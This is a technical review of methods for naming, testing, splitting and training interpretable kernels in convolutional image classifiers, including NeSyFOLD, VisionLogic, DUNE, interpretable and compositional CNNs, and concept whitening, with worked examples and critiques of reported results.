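Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming of NeSyFOLD's kernels in a similar way. They used ADE20k, a collection of photographs, each with a segmentation mask that records which object every pixel belongs to. The algorithm takes the 10 images with the highest norms for a kernel and enlarges their feature maps to cover the images. It then calculates the share of the active region that each concept in the mask fills, adds up these shares over the 10 images, and rescales the totals to sum to one.

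Suppose the totals for a kernel are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. The margin sets how far below the highest total a concept can be and still be included in the name. With a margin of 0.1, the kernel is named "cabinets1_door1", or "cabinets2_door1" if another kernel is already named "cabinets1". With a margin of 0.05, the name would include only cabinets, and with a margin of 0.4, it would include all three concepts.

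Padalkar and colleagues call their score IoU, and Sawant and Krejčí repeat the name in their review, but it is actually

|A ∩ L| / |A|

The denominator is the active region alone, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the object lies outside it. This can change the name. Suppose a kernel's active region covers 100 pixels, of which 60 are on a wall and 40 on a tap:

| Object | Size of object | Overlap with active region | NeSyFOLD's score | True IoU |
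|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1,000 pixels | 60 pixels | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Tap | 50 pixels | 40 pixels | 0.40 | 0.36 |

NeSyFOLD would name the kernel after the wall, although the kernel's active region covers most of the tap and only a small part of the wall. The score therefore tends to favour large things such as walls, roads and trees. VGG16 makes this worse because its last convolutional layer produces 14×14 maps. Each value in a map covers a 16×16-pixel patch of the image, so the active region around a small object always includes some background.

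The algorithm also names every kernel after the concept with the highest score, however weak the match, so a kernel like TreesMisc would get an ordinary label. It can only use names that appear as labels in the masks. Where no masks exist, Padalkar and colleagues suggest making them with a segmentation model, perhaps only for the images that activate each kernel most.

Names can make rules look simpler than they are. In their 2023 workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues show a labelled rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens that uses 13 kernels, eight of them named "cabinet" (cabinet1 to cabinet8). They translate the first kitchen rule to mean that an image is a kitchen if it has cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. But the exception for beds applies only if the bed kernel is active and cabinet2 is inactive, so an image with both kernels active can still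 be a kitchen under this rule. The translation leaves this out because the names don't show how cabinet2 differs from the other cabinets.

### Testing a name

A name based on a kernel's top 10 images describes only its strongest responses. If the kernel is active on a quarter of 12,000 training images, those 10 are one in 300 of the images on which it is active. The name therefore has to be tested on other images, including some that activate the kernel weakly.

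A kernel's name also has to be accurate in both positive and negated antecedents, and it can be good enough for the first but not the second. Suppose 40 of 100 test images contain grass, and the grass kernel is active on 20 images, 18 of which contain grass. "Grass" is then right for 90% of the images on which the kernel is active. However, 22 of the 80 images on which it is inactive also contain grass, so "¬Grass" is misleading for more than a quarter of them.

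Padalkar and colleagues tested whether active kernels matched their names, but not whether the named concepts always activated the kernels. For each test image that the rules had classified correctly, they looked at the active kernels in the rule that applied. They covered everything outside each kernel's active region and checked by eye whether any concept in the kernel's name was still visible. A kernel's adherence is the share of images that passed this check.

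Adherence rose with the margin, as Padalkar and colleagues expected, because a higher margin puts more concepts in the name and one visible concept is enough to pass. Suppose a kernel's active region shows cabinets in 50 of 100 images, a door in 40, and both in 10. The same kernel then has an adherence of 50% with the name "cabinets" and 80% with the name "cabinets door". A name that listed everything found in kitchens would score close to 100% but be useless. Adherence should therefore be reported with the number of concepts in the name, as they do.

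The test is also lenient in other ways. It leaves out images that the rules misclassified, where a wrong name might have shown up. It also leaves out inactive kernels, so it doesn't test negated antecedents. The researchers judged the images themselves.

In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a CNN on deserts, highways and lakes, extracted and labelled its rules, and then added a handwritten rule that an image is a beach if the sand and water kernels are both active. The network had no beach class, yet the rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. This is a good test because it applies the kernels' names to a new kind of scene. But they tried the rule only on beaches. A rule that called every image a beach would have recognised all 1,000, so we would also need to know how often the sand and water kernels are both active on deserts and lakes.

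One way to include weak responses is to predict the kernel's response from its name. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score called SIM@1. It assigns each unit a single concept, and a separate image-text model estimates how strongly that concept is present in each held-out image. The score is the correlation between the response predicted from these estimates and the unit's actual response. A name that fits only the top images scores badly, because the score also covers images on which the unit responds weakly or not at all. The main weakness is that the separate model's errors count against the name.

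### Removing the object

All these tests are correlational. If grass usually appears next to sand in the photographs, a kernel that responds to sand could be mistaken for a grass kernel. Changing the image can show which of the two the kernel responds to.

*VisionLogic* does this by blurring parts of the image. It uses the numbers that enter a network's final layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, each of these numbers is the average of one feature map. For each image, the method ranks the numbers by how much they add to the predicted class's score and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that reproduce the prediction. One is often enough for ResNet-50. For each class, the method sets a kernel's threshold to the kernel's lowest value among the training images of that class for which it selected the kernel.

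The method then uses a heatmap to find the areas most responsible for the kernel's response, and blurs boxes around them. If the kernel stays active, the method adds areas with weaker heatmap values and blurs again, until the kernel's response falls below its threshold. If that never happens, the method repeats the search with a second type of heatmap.

On 100 photographs, the search succeeded for 116 of the 129 kernel responses it tested in ResNet-50. Blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area succeeded for 105, so the heatmaps help only a little. The successful boxes were also large, covering a median of 46% of the image in the guided search and 61% in the random one. Blurring half a photograph removes many things at once, so it doesn't show that the kernel responds to any one of them in particular.

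A kernel only just above its threshold can also switch off after a tiny change. The researchers acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images, so a kernel may be reacting to the blur. A stricter test of the name "grass" would replace the grass with bare ground and, separately, alter an equally large patch of something else. If the name is right, the kernel's response should fall in the first case and stay roughly the same in the second.

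The opposite intervention is to strengthen a concept, as Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) do in *ConceptFlow*. They give each kernel a score for every concept on a fixed list instead of a single name. To get the scores, they generate a picture of the pattern the kernel has learned, lay it over an input image, and have an additional trained module rate the result against the list. When they brightened the corner of a handwritten 7, the scores for "cornered shape" and "digit 7" both rose, as they should. But this is one example, and it tests the module at least as much as the kernel. The module also divides a fixed total among the concepts, so a kernel that matches nothing on the list still gets scores.

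To measure how much the network relies on a kernel, one can set the kernel's feature map to zero, run the remaining layers and see how much the output changes. This is worth doing before putting the kernel in a rule, but it doesn't test whether the kernel's name is right, because a kernel can be essential to the network and still have the wrong name.

*VisionLogic* also includes a test with people. Of the 531 participants recruited, 465 passed the screening. They saw images with the network's classifications and, in most groups, an explanation. They then had to predict how the network would classify new images shown without explanations. ACE and CRAFT are two established methods that look for recurring visual concepts. The table gives the average accuracy of the predictions over three sessions.

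| Classes | No explanation | Heatmap | ACE | CRAFT | *VisionLogic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68% | 63% | 69% | 61% | 85% |
| Otter or beaver | 89% | 89% | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 84% |

For huskies and wolves, the improvement over every other group was statistically significant. For otters and beavers, it was significant compared with ACE and CRAFT. For foxes, people did best with no explanation. Asking people to predict the network's behaviour is a much better test of an explanation than asking whether they like it, and three of the four types of explanation mostly failed to help. The participants saw boxes drawn on images, not names or rules, so the study supports showing people the part of the image that a kernel depends on but does not show whether a word would help as much.

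### When one name is not enough

Some kernels will fail these tests because they respond to several things. An easy remedy is to name a kernel separately for each class. *VisionLogic* sets its thresholds by class for this reason. One ResNet-50 kernel responded to fox ears in some images and church tops in others, so we could call its atom "ears" in a rule about foxes and "church top" in a rule about churches. The researchers point out that both are triangular. If "triangular tip" described the kernel well, the kernel would have only one meaning, so whether a kernel counts as polysemantic depends partly on which words we try.

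Naming by class works less well for kernels that many classes share. In ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, the method selected one feature in at least 1% of the training images for 534 of the 1,000 classes, so someone would have to check that feature's name 534 times. Naming by class also doesn't help when a kernel has several meanings within one class, as with the kernel that responded to both the tail and the paws of squirrels.

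Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) used position to separate such mixtures in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*. A kernel that responds to both the head and the tail of an animal peaks in different places relative to the rest of the body. Their method, which needs no part labels, looks for peaks that keep a consistent position relative to other patterns and makes each one a node in a graph. The graph has one level for each convolutional layer it covers, and its links record which patterns occur together and how they are arranged. They tested whether a node marked the same part of the object in different images. They also used the nodes to locate parts, which worked better than the methods they compared it with.

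Townsend and colleagues note that an explanatory graph represents only parts that are present, whereas their rules can also require a kernel to be inactive. They suggest adding the graph's separation of kernel meanings to ERIC. This would take more than new labels, because an activation norm discards the positions the graph depends on. A condition such as "kernel 88 is active" would have to become something like "kernel 88 is active where the head should be".

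### Merging kernels that respond alike

The eight cabinet kernels are the reverse problem, with one name for several kernels. In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues dealt with this by grouping kernels before learning the rules. They take the 10 images that activate each kernel most and compare the feature maps of different kernels using cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

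Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers at the same position in the two maps, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the L2 norms. The result is 1 if one map is a scaled copy of the other, and 0 if the kernels never respond in the same place. Kernels whose similarity passes a chosen threshold form a group, and each group gets one column in the table of true and false values.

They compared rule sets with and without grouping on ten data sets. On nine of them, grouping made the rules shorter and changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The number of antecedents fell from 28 to 11 for bathrooms and bedrooms, from 131 to 83 for five types of room, and from 418 to 320 for traffic signs. On the tenth, ten types of room, the rule set grew from 78 antecedents to 184 and accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, but the results varied so much between runs that neither change means much.

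Getting the same accuracy from fewer antecedents suggests that many of the separate kernels were redundant. But grouping doesn't separate meanings. If one kernel in a group responds to both cabinets and doors, the group does too. The labelling algorithm also couldn't yet name groups, so the shorter rules had no automatic labels.

### Splitting a kernel into parts

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network trained on the activations of one layer. At each position in the image, it converts the numbers from all the kernels into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from this list. Because few features can be active at once, training tends to make each one stand for something specific. If a kernel responds to both cars and lakes, the autoencoder may give them separate features, because the other kernels respond differently in the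 two cases. The rebuilt numbers never match the originals exactly, so passing them to the later layers slightly changes those layers' input.

Bağcı and colleagues avoid this error by splitting the unit's own weights. Their method, DUNE, collects the image positions at which a unit responds most strongly. At each position, it multiplies every incoming activation by its weight, which gives the contribution of each unit in the layer below. It rescales the contributions so that only their proportions matter, then groups positions with similar proportions. If wheels drive the unit at some positions and ripples at others, the two sets of positions should end up in different groups.

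DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit for each group. A weight that matters clearly more to one group goes to that group's subunit. If no group stands out, all the subunits get an equal share of the weight. Sometimes several subunits, but not all, share a weight. The method also divides the unit's bias, the constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for wheels, 3 for ripples and 1 for a horizon, with a bias of −1. DUNE finds two groups, cars and lakes. The car subunit gets the whole weight for wheels, and the lake subunit gets the whole weight for ripples. The horizon contributes about equally to both groups, so each subunit gets half its weight, 0.5. Each subunit also gets half the bias, −0.5.

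| Image | Wheels | Ripples | Horizon | Original unit | Car subunit | Lake subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Lake | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The original unit responds about equally to both images, while each subunit responds strongly to only one. The subunits' weights add up to the original unit's weights, so their responses always add up to its response. The network sums these responses before processing them further, so its output for any image is the same as before the split, apart from rounding errors.

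This guarantee covers only the network's function. It doesn't mean that each subunit has a single meaning, since any division of the weights, even a random one, would be equally exact. When Bağcı and colleagues split the weights at random, the subunits were much less coherent than DUNE's on all three of their measures. The number of subunits also depends on the settings; a smaller minimum group size, for example, produces more of them. The researchers adjusted such settings to get about as many subunits as the autoencoders had features. So if DUNE splits a kernel into four, that is weak evidence that the kernel has exactly four meanings.

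To test the meanings, the evaluation combined SIM@1 with two measures based on the images that activate a unit most. In the first, three AI models that can interpret images compared the top nine images of units from different methods and picked the more coherent set. The second, C-Score, measures how similar the top 100 images are in the network's representation. Most of the experiments used DINOv2, an image model that is not a CNN. On DINOv2, DUNE raised the C-Score from 36 to 65 and SIM@1 from 10 to 34, the highest values among the 12 methods in the main comparison, and ranked second in the AI models' comparisons.

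They also tested one CNN, ConvNeXt V2. For the autoencoders, the last column shows how much of the variation in the original activations each one reproduced.

| Method | Judges' rank | C-Score | SIM@1 | Network accuracy | Activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 6 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.74% | 100% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.70% | 85% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.69% | 84% |
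| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 86.67% | 84% |
| DUNE | 4 | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.74% | 100% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.66% | 74% |

DUNE has the highest C-Score here, so the strongest responses of its subunits do look more alike. But its SIM@1 is almost the same as that of the original units, which means a single concept predicts a subunit's response across all images hardly better than it predicts an ordinary unit's. SIM@1 matters more for a rule, because an atom can be true or false of any image. Three of the four autoencoders did much better on it.

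The autoencoders also lowered this network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On DINOv2, most of them lowered it by one to seven points, so exactness mattered more there. Still, the two versions of the first network, with accuracies of 86.74% and 86.70%, could in principle disagree on as many as 27% of images. The fidelity of the version with the autoencoder therefore needs to be measured, while with DUNE it is 100% by construction.

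Names for autoencoder features may also stop applying after retraining. On DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues trained each type three times with different random starting values and measured how closely the features matched. The similarity was 59% for BatchTopK, 51% for Matryoshka and 87% for Archetypal, which is designed to be stable. Repeated runs of DUNE gave 92%. With the less stable types, anyone who had named the features would have to redo much of the work after retraining.

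Bağcı and colleagues also intervened on the subunits in an image-captioning model. They suppressed the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?", then checked whether the new caption still mentioned the cake and the other objects. At settings that removed the target object from just over half the captions, the captions kept 67% of the other objects with DUNE, 60% with the Matching Pursuit autoencoder and 41% with the original units. This is good evidence that splitting separates things the original units had mixed, at least in that model. But even with DUNE, a third of the other objects disappeared too, so the separation was far from complete.

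Using DUNE's subunits as atoms would take further work, because DUNE currently covers only dense layers and 1×1 convolutions, and the kernels that ERIC and NeSyFOLD use in VGG16 are 3×3. A 3×3 kernel also computes a weighted sum, so an extension seems feasible. The earlier *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* splits convolutional kernels exactly, but it requires labelled examples and leaves an uninterpretable remainder.

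Another obstacle is that subunits, unlike ordinary feature maps in VGG16, can have negative values. The L1 and L2 norms ignore the sign, so a lake subunit with strongly negative values all over an image would count as active. The threshold would have to apply to something else, such as the sum of the positive values. DUNE also splits each unit independently, so subunits of different units can have the same meaning, and a rule set with eight cabinets could easily end up with more.

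## Training ordinary kernels to stand for object parts

Changing the training so that fewer mixed kernels arise reduces the work of splitting them and naming the pieces afterward. Ordinary training rewards only correct classifications, so it does not discourage a kernel from responding to both the head and the legs of a cat. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025), which presents a method for finding recurring points on objects, reports that a large share of kernels learned only noise, and that even kernels with one specific pattern did not respond to it consistently.

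### One area per feature map

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make each kernel in the last layers respond to one part of one object class, such as a cat's head. Their method needs class labels but no part labels. They take a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, add one convolutional layer on top, and continue training with an extra loss, or penalty, for each kernel in the top two convolutional layers.

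A part can appear anywhere in a picture, so the method has one template for each cell of the feature map. The template describes what the map should look like if the part is at that cell. A cell at distance d from the part gets the weight

τ × max(1 − β × d / n, −1)

where n is the width of the map, and d is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two cells. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 14×14 maps, which gives 196 templates with these weights:

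| Distance from the part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | τ | 0.71τ | 0.43τ | 0.14τ | −0.14τ | −0.43τ | −0.71τ | −τ |

The formula reaches zero at a distance of 3.5. Away from the edges of the map, the 25 cells with positive weights form a diamond seven cells wide. This is 112 pixels, half the width of the image, so a "part" can be quite large.

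When the network classifies an image, it finds the strongest cell in each map, multiplies the map by the template for that cell and sets negative results to zero. Suppose a kernel responds to a cat with 10 at the ear, 7 in the next cell and 9 at a paw eight cells away. Masking changes these values to 10τ, 5τ and 0, so the response at the paw doesn't reach the later layers. The class isn't known in advance, so the network masks every image the same way. If a cat kernel responds weakly to a bus, the strongest part of that response still reaches the later layers.

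### The loss behind the mask

Masking hides the paw from later layers, but the kernel still responds to it. The loss is supposed to change the kernel itself. It uses the 196 templates and a negative template, which has −τ in every cell and represents images without the part. The score for how well a map fits a template is the sum of the map's cells, each multiplied by the template's weight for that cell. A map with a single response of 10 scores 10τ on the template for that cell. Adding a second response of 10 at least seven cells away reduces that score to 0. On the negative template, the map with both responses scores −20τ, while an empty map gets the best possible score, 0.

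The method then turns the scores into probabilities. For a map x and a template T, p(x|T) is e raised to the power of the score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all training images. With the settings in the paper, all 197 templates have the same prior probability, p(T) = 1/197. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log[ p(x|T) / p(x) ]

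Mutual information is high when a map leaves little doubt about which template it belongs to. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss can be split into three terms:

Loss = −H(T) + H(T⁺ or T⁻ | X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺ | x)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that decision trees also use. T⁺ stands for the 196 positive templates and T⁻ for the negative one. The first term is constant. The second measures uncertainty about whether the part is present, which is low if the kernel responds clearly to one class and barely to the others. The third measures uncertainty about where the part is, which is low if the map has one clear peak.

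As a shortcut, training assigns each kernel to the class whose images activate it most on average. It then considers only the template at the strongest cell for images of that class, and only the negative template for all other images. This generally strengthens responses near the peak, weakens those more than three cells away, and weakens every response to other classes. The extended version of the paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), gives a gradient that lacks the minus sign derived in its appendix, so reimplementations should use the appendix's version.

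Neither uncertainty term requires the part to be the same in every image. A kernel that peaked on the ear of one cat and the paw of the next could satisfy both terms, as long as it had one peak per image and ignored other animals. The only constraint against this is that a kernel applies the same weights everywhere, so it tends to respond to things that look alike. Testing is needed to find out whether that tendency is enough to keep a kernel on the same part.

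### How well the kernels match parts

The main test, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection to labelled parts. A kernel's active region matches a part if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.2, five times the original threshold. Two regions of equal size reach 0.2 if they share a third of their pixels. The kernel's score is the fraction of images on which it matches the part it matches most often.

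Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate network for each of six animals from Pascal VOC, to tell that animal from everything else. The average score of VGG16's kernels rose from 0.495 to 0.770. When one network had to recognise all six animals, the score rose from 0.710 to 0.938 with a logistic loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and from 0.723 to 0.897 with the usual softmax loss. Other architectures gained less reliably. With a separate network for each animal, the average for VGG-S, a smaller network, rose only from 0.257 to 0.390, and its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

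These are large improvements for VGG16, but the labelled parts are broad. A bird's "torso" includes its neck and wings. The test also uses the maps after the mask has removed the cat's paw, so some of the increase may come from the mask cleaning up the maps rather than from changes in the kernels. The papers don't report this score for a network with the mask but without the loss.

They do report such a comparison for their second test, location instability. If a kernel detects the shoulder, the cell where it responds most strongly should stay at a similar distance from the head in every image. The test measures how much this distance varies, as a share of the image diagonal, over the 100 images with the strongest responses. The test would not make sense for snakes, because their parts move too much relative to each other.

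This test partly measures what the loss trained. A kernel with two equal peaks will jump between them from image to image, and the loss penalises second peaks. However, the test also checks whether the one remaining peak falls on the same part in different images, which the loss does not require. These are the results for VGG16 on the six Pascal animals, where lower is better:

| Network | Added top layer | Layer below it |
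|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | no such layer | 0.139 |
| VGG16 with an extra ordinary layer | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Mask without the loss | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| Mask and loss | 0.096 | 0.126 |

In the added layer, the loss made no difference. The mask seems to account for most of the gain there, probably because the kernels receive maps that the mask in the layer below has already reduced to one area each. In that lower layer, which is VGG16's original last convolutional layer, the loss helped only a little. On a 224×224 image, the variation was about 44 pixels with ordinary training, 42 with the mask and 40 with the mask and the loss. The loss helped more on a set of 30 animals, reducing the variation from about 43 pixels to 37.

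The loss had a much clearer effect on which classes a kernel responded to. With the loss, the average peak response in the VGG16 for all six animals was 949 for a kernel's own class and 82 for other classes, a ratio of about 12. With only the mask, the values were 41 and 13, a ratio of about three. The loss also raised the share of a kernel's total response that fell inside the positive area of the mask from 37% to 57%, but the loss rewards almost exactly this.

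Zhang and colleagues used single kernels to tell birds from random images by checking whether the strongest cell in a kernel's map exceeded the best possible threshold. This test is almost the same as an atom in the rules of ERIC and NeSyFOLD, except that their atoms use a norm of the whole map. The average kernel was right on 72.1% of images in an ordinary VGG16 and 82.4% in an interpretable one. Converting responses to true or false should therefore lose less information with interpretable kernels.

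The researchers also named the kernels by hand. In the network for cats, 56% of the kernels responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. Rules extracted from this network could easily contain dozens of antecedents called "cat eye", which is more repetition than NeSyFOLD's eight cabinets. The method makes a kernel's response more compact but doesn't match it to a part that has a name. Some kernels responded to areas with no obvious name, such as where the neck meets the head.

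### The effect on accuracy

For VGG16, the accuracy results depend on the task:

| Task | Ordinary VGG16 | Interpretable VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| One Pascal animal against everything else | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| One of 30 other animals against everything else | 98.58% | 96.67% |
| Birds against everything else | 98.91% | 96.51% |
| All six Pascal animals, logistic loss | 97.97% | 98.50% |
| All six Pascal animals, softmax loss | 89.71% | 91.60% |

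In the first row, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%. With six classes, accuracy rose. The logistic figures are higher than the softmax ones because they average over the separate yes-or-no answers for each image, most of which are easy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear kernels early in training make the rest of the learning easier when there are several classes. This is possible, but the interpretable network also has an extra convolutional layer, and the accuracy comparison does not include an ordinary network with that layer. It is also unsettled whether units with a single meaning generally help or hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites Wang and colleagues, who found that networks performed better with fewer such units, and Yan and colleagues, who found that more capable networks had more of them.

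The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool. For VGG-M, another smaller network, the average image change needed to cause a mistake fell by about a fifth.

The kind of images matters more when choosing this method. Zhang and colleagues say that each image must contain a single object and that the method cannot represent textures. They also say that each class needs its own kernels, because the loss assumes that classes don't share parts. A layer of 512 kernels has about 85 for each of six animals but fewer than one for each of 1,000 classes. The road scenes that Townsend and colleagues used contain many objects, and their best clue may be a texture such as sand or grass, so the method could do badly on them even if it works well on cropped photographs of cats.

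### Residual networks and irregular regions

Neither paper tested residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose skip connections add the input of a group of layers to its output. After this addition, a feature map is the sum of a kernel's response and the corresponding earlier map, so a loss on the map no longer applies to that kernel's response alone.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, later filled this gap while testing their own method. On single Pascal animals, accuracy was 97.77% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 93.30% with the interpretable CNN's method and 96.90% with their compositional CNN. On DenseNet-121, which also has many shortcuts between layers, the accuracies were 98.29%, 96.55% and 97.52%. The interpretable CNN's method can therefore be used on such networks, but it triples the error rate on ResNet-18.

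Shen and colleagues object that the interpretable CNN can represent only "ball-like areas". This limit comes from the diamond shape in its templates. A kernel for the sky behind a bird should respond across the whole background, but the template penalises this. Their compositional CNN has no templates. It divides a layer's kernels into groups, and training rewards similar maps within a group and different maps across groups.

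The similarity of two kernels is the correlation between their maps over the training images, plus 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For each group, the method divides the total similarity within the group by the total similarity between the group and all kernels, and training is designed to raise this ratio. Suppose there are four kernels in two pairs. If none of their maps correlate, each pair's ratio is 6/10, counting each kernel's similarity of 2 with itself. If the correlation rises to 0.9 within the pairs and falls to −0.5 between them, the ratio becomes 7.8/9.8, or about 0.8. A clustering algorithm regroups the kernels after each pass through the training images. Shen and colleagues used five groups for birds and the other animals.

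This allows a group to cover a wing, a whole body or the sky. But a group whose kernels all respond to both heads and legs would also have a high ratio if the other groups responded elsewhere. The objective ensures that the kernels in a group respond similarly, and a shared meaning has to emerge from that similarity.

To test this, Shen and colleagues measured the entropy of the parts that each kernel's active region covered. A kernel that always covers the head scores 0. Compositional CNNs did better than both ordinary and interpretable CNNs when the kernels of each network together covered the same share of the image. Ordinary kernels were hardly more consistent than feature maps that the researchers had shuffled between images. This result and Zhou and colleagues' finding that most kernels have a recognisable theme can both hold, because the two tests measure different things. A kernel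 that responds to birds in general would pass Zhou and colleagues' test but score badly on separating a bird's head from its tail.

When a single VGG16 had to classify all the animals, the compositional version was less accurate (87.5%) than the ordinary one (89.7%). For this case, Shen and colleagues added a second loss that pushes images of the same class to activate the same groups. They report 91.6% accuracy for the interpretable CNN, the same figure that Zhang and colleagues had published. Since Shen and colleagues slightly modified their own VGG16, the two methods may not have started from the same network.

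### Kernels for classes

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, aim only for kernels that each respond to one class or a few. Their method does not constrain which part of the object a kernel responds to. It learns a table of gates with a row for each class and a column for each kernel in the last convolutional layer. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, and the largest gate in every column is 1, so each kernel belongs fully to at least one class.

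In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each kernel's response by its gate for the correct class. Suppose a kernel has a gate of 1 for planes, 0.3 for ships and 0 for cats. A response of 10 stays at 10 on a photograph of a plane, shrinks to 3 on a ship and disappears on a cat. To classify the cat correctly, the network has to rely on kernels with open cat gates. The full objective is

Loss = CE(without gates) + λ₁ × CE(with gates) + λ₂ × penalty

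CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The penalty applies when the sum of all gates exceeds a chosen limit, because otherwise the network could open every gate. There are no gates at test time, since choosing the right row would require knowing the class.

Optimising everything at once converged poorly, so Liang and colleagues alternated between rounds with and without gates. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they trained a residual network with 64 kernels in its last layer, using gates in every third round. Typically, each class ended up with about six kernels of its own, and the classes shared the remaining four. Unlike the interpretable CNN, the method allows this sharing, which makes sense for similar classes such as cars and trucks.

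Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. The kernels' class-specificity, measured as the average mutual information between each kernel's response and its best-matching class, rose from 0.112 to 0.160.

When Liang and colleagues removed the kernels with a plane gate above 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. But an ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of its kernels that responded most to planes. The gates therefore identify kernels that the network needs for a class, which a correlation alone could not show. In a second network, trained on Pascal animals, single kernels also located the objects better. For cats, the average IoU between a kernel's active region and the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47.

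None of this shows what a plane kernel detects. It might respond to wings, engines or blue sky. Shen and colleagues criticise class-specific kernels for this reason, and the problem is serious for rules. If the only accurate name for a kernel is "plane", the rule "plane kernel active → plane" is almost circular. The rule can still help diagnose mistakes by showing which classes the network confused, but it doesn't explain why the network classified an image as a plane.

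### Concepts from labelled examples

Under all three of these objectives, each kernel's meaning is determined during training, whereas concept whitening lets people choose the meanings. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) collect example images for each concept they want, such as "bed" or "airplane". These examples can come from a different data set, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

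The method replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each feature map, with a step that works on all the maps in a layer together. It first whitens them by subtracting the means and transforming the values so that every dimension has the same variance and no two dimensions correlate. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation. The method can therefore rotate them freely, and it chooses the rotation that maximises

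Σ_j (average of dimension j over the examples of concept j)

while keeping all the dimensions at right angles. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions after whitening, and the bed examples average (0.6, 0.8) while the airplane examples average (0.8, −0.6). The best rotation turns the first axis to (0.6, 0.8) and the second to (0.8, −0.6). The bed examples then average 1 on the bed axis and 0 on the airplane axis, and the airplane examples do the opposite.

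Each axis in concept whitening is a weighted combination of all the layer's original maps, but it has a value at every position, so it could serve as a kernel with a name from the start. Chen and colleagues report that a network already trained in the ordinary way needs at most one more pass through the training data to be about as accurate with concept whitening as without it. This makes the method attractive if people already know which concepts they need.

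An axis's name still needs testing. In early layers, the images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or silver objects on blue backgrounds, and those for "bed" had warm colours. These layers could not yet represent the objects, so the axes captured colours associated with them instead. Chen and colleagues consider this a useful way to see how a concept develops from layer to layer. But in a rule, an atom called "airplane" that means "white on blue" would be misleading.

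Whitening is also a poor fit for concepts that tend to occur together. Beds and bedside lamps usually appear together, so perfect detectors for them would correlate. Whitening forces the correlation between the axes to zero across the data, so at least one axis has to differ from a perfect detector. This matters less for concepts that rarely occur together, such as beds and airplanes.

### Newer training methods

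Wan and colleagues say research on the convolutional layers is still at an early stage and mostly limited to the top layers. Newer training methods don't always make individual units clearer. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports on one that did not.

Miličević and Grbić (2025) measured a large effect in *NM-Hebb*, but on textures. In the first phase of their method, an extra loss keeps the average response of each kernel in one chosen layer close to that kernel's average weight. A tiny second network adjusts the strength of this loss according to the current classification error. In the second phase, the main network trains on pairs of images, and another loss pulls its internal representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

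They then applied Network Dissection to the 512 kernels in the last block of a ResNet-18 and counted those that matched a labelled texture with an IoU of at least 0.05:

| Data set | Ordinary training | After the first phase | After both phases | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74 | 285 | 314 | 88.7%, 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58 | 185 | 201 | 66.1%, 74.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 65 | 210 | 225 | 51.0%, 60.0% |

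The number of texture kernels more than tripled on all three data sets while accuracy improved, so making kernels clearer does not have to reduce accuracy. But no kernel passed the threshold for an object, a part or a colour. The networks had learned from images only 32 or 64 pixels wide, which may be too small for parts. Miličević and Grbić also count kernels, not different textures, so many of the 314 could respond to the same few patterns. The increase is real but hard to explain, because the first loss does not refer to textures and applies to an earlier layer than the one they examined. The extra texture kernels might be most useful for the road scenes, where an atom for "gravel" or "sand" would be valuable, but nobody has tried that yet.

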